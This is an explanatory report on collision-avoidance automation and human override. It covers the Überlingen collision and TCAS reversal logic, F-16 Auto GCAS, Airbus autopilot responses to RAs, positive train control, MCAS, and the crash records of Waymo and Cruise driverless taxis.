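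Neither airline had prepared its pilots for what happened. The Boeing's crew had practised RAs in a simulator, but never with a controller giving the opposite instruction. The Tupolev's crew had taken a course and an examination but had no simulator equipped with TCAS. Russia did not require TCAS for domestic flights, and the two pilots at the controls had flown only 16 international flights with it between them that year. Their airline said its pilots had never faced a real alert.

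The BFU suggested that the instructor may have trusted the controller more than the equipment, or may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite instruction, but it could not establish which. It thought the crew would have followed the RA if the controller had not spoken first.

Russia's own rules of the air provided a third set of directions. They required a pilot on a collision course at the same altitude to descend if the other aircraft was on the left and climb if it was on the right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so if both crews had followed that rule, the Tupolev would have descended, the Boeing would have climbed, and they would have missed each other. The accident happened over Germany, where the rule did not apply, and the BFU considered right of way to be of no practical importance in this case. Still, the example shows the danger of mixing the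 Russian rule with the paired RAs, even though each was a safe solution on its own.

### What the pilots could see

Good visibility did not enable the two crews to avoid the collision themselves. The Tupolev's crew had followed the Boeing on their display for more than two minutes and had seen its lights about 56 seconds before impact. Their navigator even said that the Boeing was going to pass beneath them, which was consistent with the RAs.

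The BFU calculated that the Boeing, seen from the Tupolev's cockpit, spanned about 2.3 milliradians when the RA sounded, the apparent size of an object 2.3 millimetres wide at a distance of one metre. Eight seconds before the collision, it spanned only 10.4 milliradians. An aircraft on a collision course also appears almost stationary in the window. At night, with no horizon or ground lights for comparison, the pilots could see the Boeing but could not judge its relative height or path in time to choose a manoeuvre.

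In a dissenting statement published with the BFU's report, Russia placed more responsibility on the Boeing's crew. They were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend, so Russia believed they had a real chance of avoiding the collision. A climb by the Boeing would probably have saved everyone, but the captain would have had to work out from a radio call, alone and within seconds, that the other crew were going to disobey their RA. If he had guessed wrong and both aircraft had climbed, he would have caused the collision himself. The BFU thought that his own RA, which came during the last second of the controller's message, probably took all his attention.

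### Why the RA takes precedence

The collision directly shows that crews need to know in advance which instruction to follow, but it does not by itself show that TCAS should outrank the controller. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, so a rule that always put the controller first might also have saved both aircraft. The reasons for choosing the RA come from the positions TCAS and the controller were in.

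TCAS had instructed both aircraft, but the controller had instructed only one. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before impact. He did not know that either crew had received an RA. The equipment did not send that information to the ground, so he could learn of it only by radio, and the Boeing's crew could not report their descent until 23 seconds after their RA, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. An RA normally appears only after the controller's separation has broken down, so that is a poor time to rely on the controller.

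On 31 January 2001, the year before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, almost collided near Yaizu in Japan. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number. TCAS then instructed the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller instead, so both aircraft descended. They missed each other by about 135 metres after the 747's crew made a violent last-moment manoeuvre that injured about 100 people. Although the controller's instruction was a mistake at Yaizu and late but workable at Überlingen, in both cases one crew obeyed the controller, the other obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

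In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow RAs "regardless of whether contrary ATC instruction is given prior to, during, or after". ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, and pilots must now follow an RA at once and never manoeuvre against it, even if a controller has instructed otherwise. They are still exempt if following the RA would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of terrain or an imminent stall take priority over RAs.

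In 2004 the BFU asked that ICAO's documents agree, and suggested adding that pilots should never "maintain a vertical rate in the opposite sense". The addition matters because the Tupolev was already descending when its RA sounded. A crew in that position might think they were continuing a manoeuvre rather than starting a new one against the RA.

Controllers had a matching duty even before the accident. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the clearance. This rule depends on the pilot's report, which may come late or go unheard, and the BFU recommended that ICAO develop an automatic message to the ground.

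### When the advice itself is wrong

The Überlingen accident also provides the best argument against obeying TCAS. The Tupolev began descending before the Boeing and was soon the lower of the two, so the Boeing would then have been safer climbing. Instead, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster. According to the BFU, the height difference shrank when they complied.

The version of TCAS II on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse an RA, but only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first RA, and at least four had to remain before the projected collision. The new direction had to be projected to give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in that new direction. At Überlingen both were descending at almost the same altitude, so the last condition prevented a reversal.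 The designers made the conditions strict because pilots would soon stop trusting instructions that flipped back and forth.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and near Yaizu. The flaw could also affect an encounter with an aircraft that had no TCAS and whose pilot was following a controller's instructions or manoeuvring by sight.

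Engineers knew about problems with reversals before the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) cites a mid-2002 estimate of 4.7 late reversals per million flight hours in European airspace, or about one every 213,000 hours, when the other aircraft was flying against its RA. The BFU reports that engineers had developed a change to the logic before the accident. In a simulation of the encounter, the modified system reversed the RAs, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had responded.

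The corrected system, version 7.1, took much longer to reach aircraft. The FAA dates approval of the version's technical standard to June 2008. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) gives December 2015 as the European deadline for all aircraft and January 2017 as ICAO's. For more than 13 years after the collision, some crews in Europe were required to obey a system with a known fault. A real drawback of binding advice is that pilots who must follow it depend on regulators and manufacturers to repair the system quickly.

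Version 7.1 deals with what the Flight Safety Foundation, quoting the FAA, calls a "vertical chase with low vertical miss distance". If both aircraft have TCAS II and one crew are not following their RA, version 7.1 can detect this and reverse both RAs. The crew who were complying are then told to go the other way, while the other crew get an RA that matches what they are already doing. With version 7.1, the Boeing's crew at Überlingen would have heard "Climb, climb now".

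MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated version 7.1 for the FAA and describes it as correcting two potential safety problems. One was the reversal logic, and the other was an instruction that pilots could misunderstand. Older versions announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to call for a slower climb or descent, and the crew had to check their instruments to find the direction of the change. Version 7.1 announces "Level off, level off" instead.

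Even with these corrections, obeying an RA will sometimes be the wrong choice. A wrong altitude from the other aircraft's transponder can still produce a wrong RA, and near the ground the system withholds some or all of its RAs, as a later section explains. But pilots have only seconds to recognise a bad RA, and good ones are far more common. The European simulations described earlier, in which one crew's failure to respond raised the risk more than tenfold, already include encounters in which the logic selected a poor RA. The simulations cannot show how often a pilot's judgement would have been better, but the difference is so large that pilots are unlikely to reduce the overall risk by ignoring the system.

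Reversals also need time. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are both descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and one crew receives an instruction to climb instead. The manufacturer's manual allows 2.5 seconds to react to an increased descent, and the BFU gives 0.35 g as the most acceleration such an instruction should need. If the same values apply to the reversal and the other aircraft keeps descending, the two end up about 760 feet apart with 20 seconds left and about 260 feet apart with ten. With five seconds left, the pilot's reaction takes up half the time and the aircraft end up about 35 feet apart, which is still a near mid-air collision if their paths cross.

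## The case for letting the machine act unless the operator overrides it

An instruction helps only if a pilot hears it, understands it and moves the controls in time. A resolution advisory (RA) that reverses in the last five seconds leaves a pilot too little time, and a fighter pilot who has fainted in a tight turn cannot react. Better advice would not help either pilot, so the remedy is to connect the collision-avoidance system to the controls and let the operator cancel the manoeuvre.

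When the machine acts by default, the aircraft makes the avoidance manoeuvre even if the crew freezes or misunderstands. Under binding advice, the same crew would fly on towards the other aircraft. The crew can still override the manoeuvre if it has information the machine lacks, such as that there is a ridge just below.

Automatic action can also avoid many nuisance alerts, because a computer that reacts in under a second can wait until a collision is nearly certain. But waiting leaves the operator less time to notice a mistake and cancel it.

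### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Three quarters of the pilots killed in F-16 fighters died by flying a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they were disoriented or had lost consciousness. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour. Warnings could not save pilots who were unable to respond, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

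An automatic alternative was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force shelved it. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a pilot and physician named Pete Mapes reviewed the programme in 2003 and found that the accident study he was given omitted flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Once he added them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

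The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map, and the software scans ahead and builds a profile of the highest ground. It also keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls upright, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If the predicted path is about to touch the terrain profile, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

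A simple minimum height would not work as well. If an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, and pulls up at $n$ times the force of gravity $g$, the height it loses in the pull-up is roughly

$$h \approx \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

If we ignore the initial roll and any change of speed, an aircraft flying at 450 knots and pulling 5 g loses about 70 feet coming out of a 10-degree dive and about 1,300 feet coming out of a 45-degree dive. An alarm at 1,500 feet would therefore give the pilot in the steep dive about a third of a second to react. In the shallow dive, it would sound about 11 seconds before the pilot had to pull up, early enough to be a nuisance.

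The designers based the system's timing on test dives that pilots flew at many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore made the system act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided. Before acting, the system shows converging arrowheads on the pilot's forward display and sounds a warning. A conscious pilot can also pull harder during the recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g, which reduces the height lost by a third according to the formula above.

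Shapiro lists the design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions ranks last because fighter pilots dive at the ground deliberately. If Auto GCAS kept interrupting them, they would probably disable it, as they had the earlier warnings. Under this ranking, the system will fail to prevent some collisions but will make very few unwanted manoeuvres.

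In one training flight, a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor radioed "Two recover" repeatedly, to no effect. With less than four seconds to impact, the automatic collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

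Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* has the latest dated count, crediting Auto GCAS with saving ten aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, a total it passed in less than six years. Because the system acts so late, few of these pilots would likely have recovered on their own.

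The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. If so, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. However, the laboratory helped develop the system and gives no calculation for the figure. The published counts also list only saves, not equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, but those crashes do not count as failures of the system. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had saved wrote that installing it earlier might have prevented both.

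Avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, because the obstacle moves and a pull-up might cause the collision. The laboratory's air-to-air version chooses from nine manoeuvres, and the aircraft exchange data to select a compatible pair. One of the nine holds the present course and briefly locks out the pilot's controls, so the pilot cannot override it until the danger has passed. The combined air and ground system did well in flight tests in 2017, but the laboratory later reported that the system still lacked a data link suitable for service.

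### An autopilot that flies the RA

Airline pilots rarely lose consciousness, so the case for automation in airliners rests on crews responding late, weakly, too strongly or not at all. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) presents the company's AP/FD (autopilot and flight director) TCAS as a technical response to the Überlingen collision. The flight director displays guidance bars that show the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

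A traffic advisory (TA) arms the mode and an RA engages it. The autopilot then targets the RA's vertical speed plus 200 feet per minute, so a climb at 1,500 feet per minute becomes one at 1,700. If the RA is to level off, the target stays at zero. If the RA only forbids a range of vertical speeds, the autopilot keeps out of that range. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of safety and performance requirements, explains that the extra 200 feet per minute puts the needle clearly inside the green zone, because pilots in Airbus's trials could misread a needle at the zone's edge.

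Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes what the crew still does when the response is automatic. After the TA, the pilot flying announces that the mode is armed and checks that the automatic throttle is on. During the RA, the pilot watches the vertical speed reach the green zone and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. When the conflict is over, the aircraft heads back towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute, and the pilot adjusts this to suit the controller's instructions. Under the SESAR requirements, the crew can block the automatic response in advance only by switching TCAS to a setting that gives no RAs.

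In 2011 the European research programme SESAR simulated what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS had such an autopilot. In the reference case, 20% of pilots ignored their RAs and the rest responded exactly as TCAS II assumes. The risk ratio was 32.3%, far higher than the ratios earlier in this report, partly because of the pilots who did not respond. The table shows the results for an autopilot that manoeuvres at 0.25 g.

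| Delay before the autopilot manoeuvres | Risk ratio if the same pilots still ignore RAs | Risk ratio if every equipped aircraft responds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |

SESAR recommended a delay of four seconds or less, because only then did the autopilot help under every assumption about who responded. But the results depend much more on who responds than on the length of the delay. With a four-second delay, having the autopilot fly for pilots who already comply lowers the ratio by 1.4 percentage points. Having it also fly for pilots who don't comply lowers the ratio by a further 18.4 points. Nearly all the benefit comes from the autopilot responding every time, rather than from it flying better than a well-trained pilot.

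The right-hand column therefore depends on pilots leaving the autopilot on. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept it on in 91% of RAs. In some of the remaining 9%, crews may have flown the manoeuvre correctly by hand. The result is encouraging, although these crews had the function as standard and had presumably trained with it. EUROCONTROL allows a delay of up to five seconds, one second more than SESAR recommended, if the autopilot manoeuvres at 0.25 g. In the simulation, that combination was slightly worse than good manual flying but still halved the risk if it made every aircraft respond.

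A faster response could also allow later alerts. SESAR tried a version of TCAS that issued its first RA three seconds later, with an autopilot that reacted after two seconds. Fewer aircraft received RAs, and some encounters in which an aircraft was about to level off 1,000 feet from another no longer produced one. The later alert made this version slightly less safe than some of the other automatic versions.

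About a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft used the function in September 2021. That share has probably risen, because Airbus has installed the function by default on new A330s since 2012 and on new A320-family aircraft since 2017. But Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) still lists it as an optional upgrade for older A320s. In April 2025 the function was not yet available with ACAS Xa, the newer avoidance logic, so an airline that chose ACAS Xa had to give up the automatic response.

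### NASA's experiment with helicopter pilots

*Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* reports a 2023 experiment by Smith, Rorie and colleagues in which pilots used the override. Twelve helicopter pilots flew a simulated electric aircraft that takes off vertically and met scripted intruders over the San Francisco Bay Area. ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version of ACAS X, gave the instructions. Unlike TCAS II, it can also tell a pilot to turn. Each pilot flew ten encounters by hand and ten in which the aircraft carried out the resolution advisory (RA) itself unless the pilot cancelled it by moving the control stick. In a third set, they responded to earlier cautions instead of waiting for the RA.

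The automatic system reacted within one second. The pilots took two seconds on average, well inside the five that ACAS Xr allows, and there were no near mid-air collisions in any condition. Automation may offer more than these results suggest, because the pilots knew that an encounter was coming and practised the same task all day, with no controller to talk to and no other traffic. Smith and colleagues thought the pilots' responses were probably the fastest one could reasonably expect with those controls.

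The pilots cancelled the automatic manoeuvre in eight of 120 encounters, mostly because it was taking them too close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data, and an override is meant for cases like this, where the pilot has information the system lacks. The pilots also cancelled the automatic return to course 14 times, usually because the aircraft was about to turn through a full circle and back into conflict with the same intruder.

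Pilots' judgement also caused problems in four encounters across the three conditions, when they tried to return to course too soon and came within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically of another aircraft. One of the four was in the automatic condition. Seven pilots preferred the automatic version and five the manual one, a narrow margin given that, as Smith and colleagues point out, the automation had always worked perfectly.

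### Positive train control

Stopping a train usually makes it safe, so trains are easier to automate than aircraft. Positive train control, which US law requires on many main lines, combines satellite positioning, radio links and computers. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, movement through wrongly set switches and entry into work zones.

The onboard computer compares the train's speed with a braking curve, the highest speed from which it can still stop before a given point. With a steady deceleration $a$ and a distance $d$ to that point, the curve is

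$$v = \sqrt{2ad}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a heavy freight train slows by 0.6 feet per second every second. From 60 miles per hour, it needs about 6,450 feet, or 1.2 miles, and nearly two and a half minutes to stop. From 30 miles per hour, it needs a quarter of that distance. The real calculation also accounts for the train's weight and the slope of the track. As the train approaches the curve, the computer warns the engineer (the driver). If the engineer does not slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes and generally brings the train to a complete stop. The engineer can keep control by braking first, so this system overrides the operator less than an Airbus does. The main harm from a needless stop is delay.

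Railroads completed positive train control in late 2020. *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic kinds of accident, and reports that train accidents per million train-miles have fallen 31% since 2005. That figure is weak evidence of the system's effect, because most of the period came before completion and the rate includes accidents that the system does not address. The reports that railroads must file would be better evidence. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, they include malfunctions, enforced stops and cases in which the system probably prevented an accident. The Federal Railroad Administration decided to keep collecting them every quarter in its notice to the industry, *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*.

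The regulator is also concerned that some crews treat the speed limit the system enforces as a safe speed. Under "restricted speed" rules, a train may have to enter track that another train occupies, so the crew must be able to stop within half the distance they can see and must never exceed 20 miles per hour. The system typically enforces only the upper limit, and it cannot detect standing equipment or a wrongly set switch. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews appear to have broken these rules or related signals. In five of them the train was moving at 20 miles per hour or less, so perfect enforcement of the limit would not have prevented the collision. Better brake engineering cannot remove the risk that crews will rely on partial automation for something it does not do.

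### Acting on bad data

The main objection to giving a machine control is that it may act forcefully on a false reading. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, although the system involved, MCAS, was a flight-control protection and not a collision-avoidance system. It pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading set it off soon after take-off. The pilots pulled the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The crews had an override, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail surface. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash. In the second crash, the crew used the switches but then could not move the surface by hand against the force of the air.

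Collision-avoidance systems also receive bad data. EASA's *AD 2017-0196* (2017), a safety order from the European aviation regulator, describes RAs issued when there was no conflict, mainly on the A320 family. Investigators traced them to one model of TCAS processor. The false RAs occurred when an aircraft with that processor and a particular satellite-positioning connection encountered another aircraft whose broadcast position was erratic. A pilot flying by hand would probably have followed such an RA too, but an autopilot would always follow it.

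Engineers can reduce the harm in several ways, some of which Boeing used when it repaired MCAS. The revised software compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilot can pull it up. A collision-avoidance system can likewise compare a broadcast position with its own radio measurement of range. But if the system requires agreement, one failed sensor can disable the protection when the danger is real. Auto GCAS's designers accepted a similar loss of protection by putting "do no harm" first.

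Keeping the manoeuvre small is another protection. The Airbus autopilot limits vertical acceleration to about a quarter of a g, and a correct response to most RAs takes an airliner only a few hundred feet from its cleared altitude. A false RA flown this way is unlikely to injure anyone unless there is a third aircraft or high ground nearby. Auto GCAS pulls much harder, but it pulls upwards and for a few seconds. MCAS was dangerous partly because it could repeat its command until the pilots ran out of height.

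Testing can show that the recovery itself works. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate is below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. That is good for a device that acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain. The tests do not show how often the system would act when it should not. Hours of ordinary flying with no activation are better evidence of that.

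The override also has to be easy to use. The NASA pilots only had to move the stick, and the Airbus display shows whether the autopilot is doing what the RA requires. For the same reason, IFALPA's condition is that the system should warn the pilot before it changes the flight path. An airliner crew usually has several seconds to use that warning. Auto GCAS leaves less than one second, and the student who had fainted could not have responded to a warning at all. His safety depended entirely on the terrain map, the sensors and the limits that engineers had set before he took off.

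## The case for leaving avoidance to the machine alone

A pilot who has fainted cannot back up a machine, and one who has had nothing to do for months may not be a much better backup. Because people are weak at monitoring, Bainbridge proposed adding automatic alarms and giving operators regular practice, by hand or on a simulator. Supporters of full automation see the same weakness as a reason to remove the operator altogether.

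Two other arguments for leaving avoidance to the machine are that some vehicles, such as drones, satellites and driverless taxis, have nobody at the controls, and that some conflicts are too frequent or too fast for people to handle one by one. In the six months to May 2026, one company's satellites made an avoidance manoeuvre about every 76 seconds.

The drawback is that nobody is left to correct the machine. In NASA's experiment, helicopter pilots cancelled manoeuvres that were taking them too close to the ground. A machine acting alone must also account for the ground and respond correctly after something has already gone wrong. Driverless cars are the best test so far, because they have driven far enough to be compared with human drivers.

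### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles that way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's safety dashboard. The dashboard compares the number of crashes they were in, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

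Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The percentages and differences on the dashboard imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones, where they would have had 58. The 95% confidence intervals, which account only for chance and treat the human figures as exact, are roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones.

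The reductions differ a lot by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
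| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. These include cases where another driver hits the taxi from behind, which a car in traffic can do little to prevent. The reduction is largest where a driver's own attention and judgement matter most, as one would expect if the software is better at avoiding collisions.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, found a similar pattern. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. On the dashboard, that reduction is a close second to the one for single-vehicle crashes. The paper was peer-reviewed, and the dashboard uses its methods, but both are Waymo's own work.

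The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes with the automation engaged met that standard. Of the crashes that met it, Waymo's cars had 64 while driverless, over about 50 million miles.

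TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although it used its own method and an earlier period. The two organisations have some connection, since Waymo's dashboard quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. However, the insurers that fund the institute would lose money if they underestimated crashes.

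### Doubts about the comparison

A common objection is that Waymo chose easy roads. Its cities have little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo replies that the human benchmark leaves out freeways too. The benchmark uses police records and mileage from the same counties, weighted towards the areas where the taxis drive most. This answers the charge of unfair comparison, but it doesn't show how the cars would do in a snowy winter.

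The weighting also matters a great deal, because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. The IIHS count differs in that it includes crashes that only damaged property, and a light knock can break an expensive sensor and push the repair bill over the reporting threshold. Even so, the 90% figure depends on the choice of benchmark. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the actual reduction would be 80%.

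Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, and admits that this national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%.

Some mistakes make Waymo look worse than it is. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts crashes involving its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, which was 3.3 per million miles in 2022. Comparing it with the national rate of crashes, which was 1.9, would nearly double Waymo's relative crash rate.

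A harder objection is that average drivers are a low standard, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many of them drive old cars. Insurance claims can help account for the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

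Nobody has comparable figures for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo says it compares its taxis with the "status quo", meaning the drivers actually on the road. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the taxis reduce injuries, but it is too favorable to the machine for deciding whether it avoids collisions better than a careful person. Still, excluding impaired and distracted drivers would have to cut the human injury rate by more than four fifths to bring it down to the taxis' rate.

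The taxis do not work entirely without people. In an unclear situation, a car can request help from remote staff, who Waymo has said give guidance but do not steer. The crash rates therefore describe a service that includes human help, and they do not show how often that help is given. Remote advice may keep a car out of an awkward spot, such as a closed street, but it is much less likely to prevent a collision that is a second away, so the car probably brakes and swerves without help.

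Deaths are still too rare to compare. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A later section calculates how many miles a proof would need. The strongest evidence so far combines serious injuries and deaths, and it rests on only three events.

Insurers want more data before they change their prices. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that members of NAMIC, the American mutual insurers' association, still lack credible data on the frequency, severity and cause of losses and on repair costs, according to the association. IIHS adds that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot work out how often those companies' cars crash.

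Comparing only the mix of crash types avoids this problem because it requires no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars and notes that the results agree in direction with Waymo's rates for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But the mix can't show the overall crash rate, because a company whose cars crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence about Waymo but only weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

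### Cruise's San Francisco crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The human driver fled.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that up to that point the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. The worst mistake came after the impact, when the car classified it as a side collision, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over.

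The Cruise robotaxi moved about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two further errors from Exponent's report. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb but had its own position wrong. The sensors were not faulty, and a wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

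The software had misread the situation, and pulling over was the wrong response, though it is usually sensible after a crash because it gets a damaged car out of traffic. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact. Such a driver would very likely have stopped and got out to look.

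An override would have needed someone in the car. At 7.7 miles per hour, a car travels 20 feet in less than two seconds, so a remote operator could hardly have understood the pictures in time, let alone stopped the car. If a machine acts alone, its engineers have to plan for avoiding the first collision and also decide what it should do when it cannot identify what it has hit. Staying still is a better default for a car than for an aircraft.

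The consequences for Cruise came partly from how it dealt with regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise reports that one of the stated reasons was that it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

The crash shows a kind of error that averages can hide. A machine may crash far less often than people and still do something in one of its crashes that almost no person would do. The crash doesn't contradict Waymo's statistics, since it involved different software and a rare sequence of events.

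### Detect-and-avoid for uncrewed aircraft

Pilots have a legal duty to look out for other aircraft whenever the weather allows, even when a controller is separating the traffic. American rules call this "see and avoid". The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft sits on the ground and cannot look out of the window, and a forward camera has a narrow view and gives a poor sense of distance. Before such aircraft can share airspace freely with others, equipment has to take over the duty, a function engineers call detect-and-avoid.

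An uncrewed aircraft's avoidance system has two jobs. The first is to stay "well clear" of other traffic. A pilot on board does this by judgement, but a computer needs a numerical threshold. One American standard for larger uncrewed aircraft sets it at 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with an additional test of the time left before the aircraft meet. The second job is to avoid a collision if the aircraft fails to stay well clear.

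TCAS II cannot do either job adequately, partly because it cannot detect gliders without transponders, which a pilot on board is supposed to see. Detect-and-avoid equipment therefore usually adds radar, on the aircraft or on the ground, and often receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. TCAS II is also designed for aircraft that can climb like an airliner, and many drones cannot.

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger uncrewed aircraft, deals with this by advising turns as well as climbs and descents. It can do so because its better sensors can determine which side the other aircraft will pass on. A drone that flies at 60 knots and can climb at only 500 feet per minute gains about 210 feet of height in 25 seconds. If it turns 90 degrees instead, it moves about 2,500 feet sideways in the same time, ignoring the seconds it needs to complete the turn.

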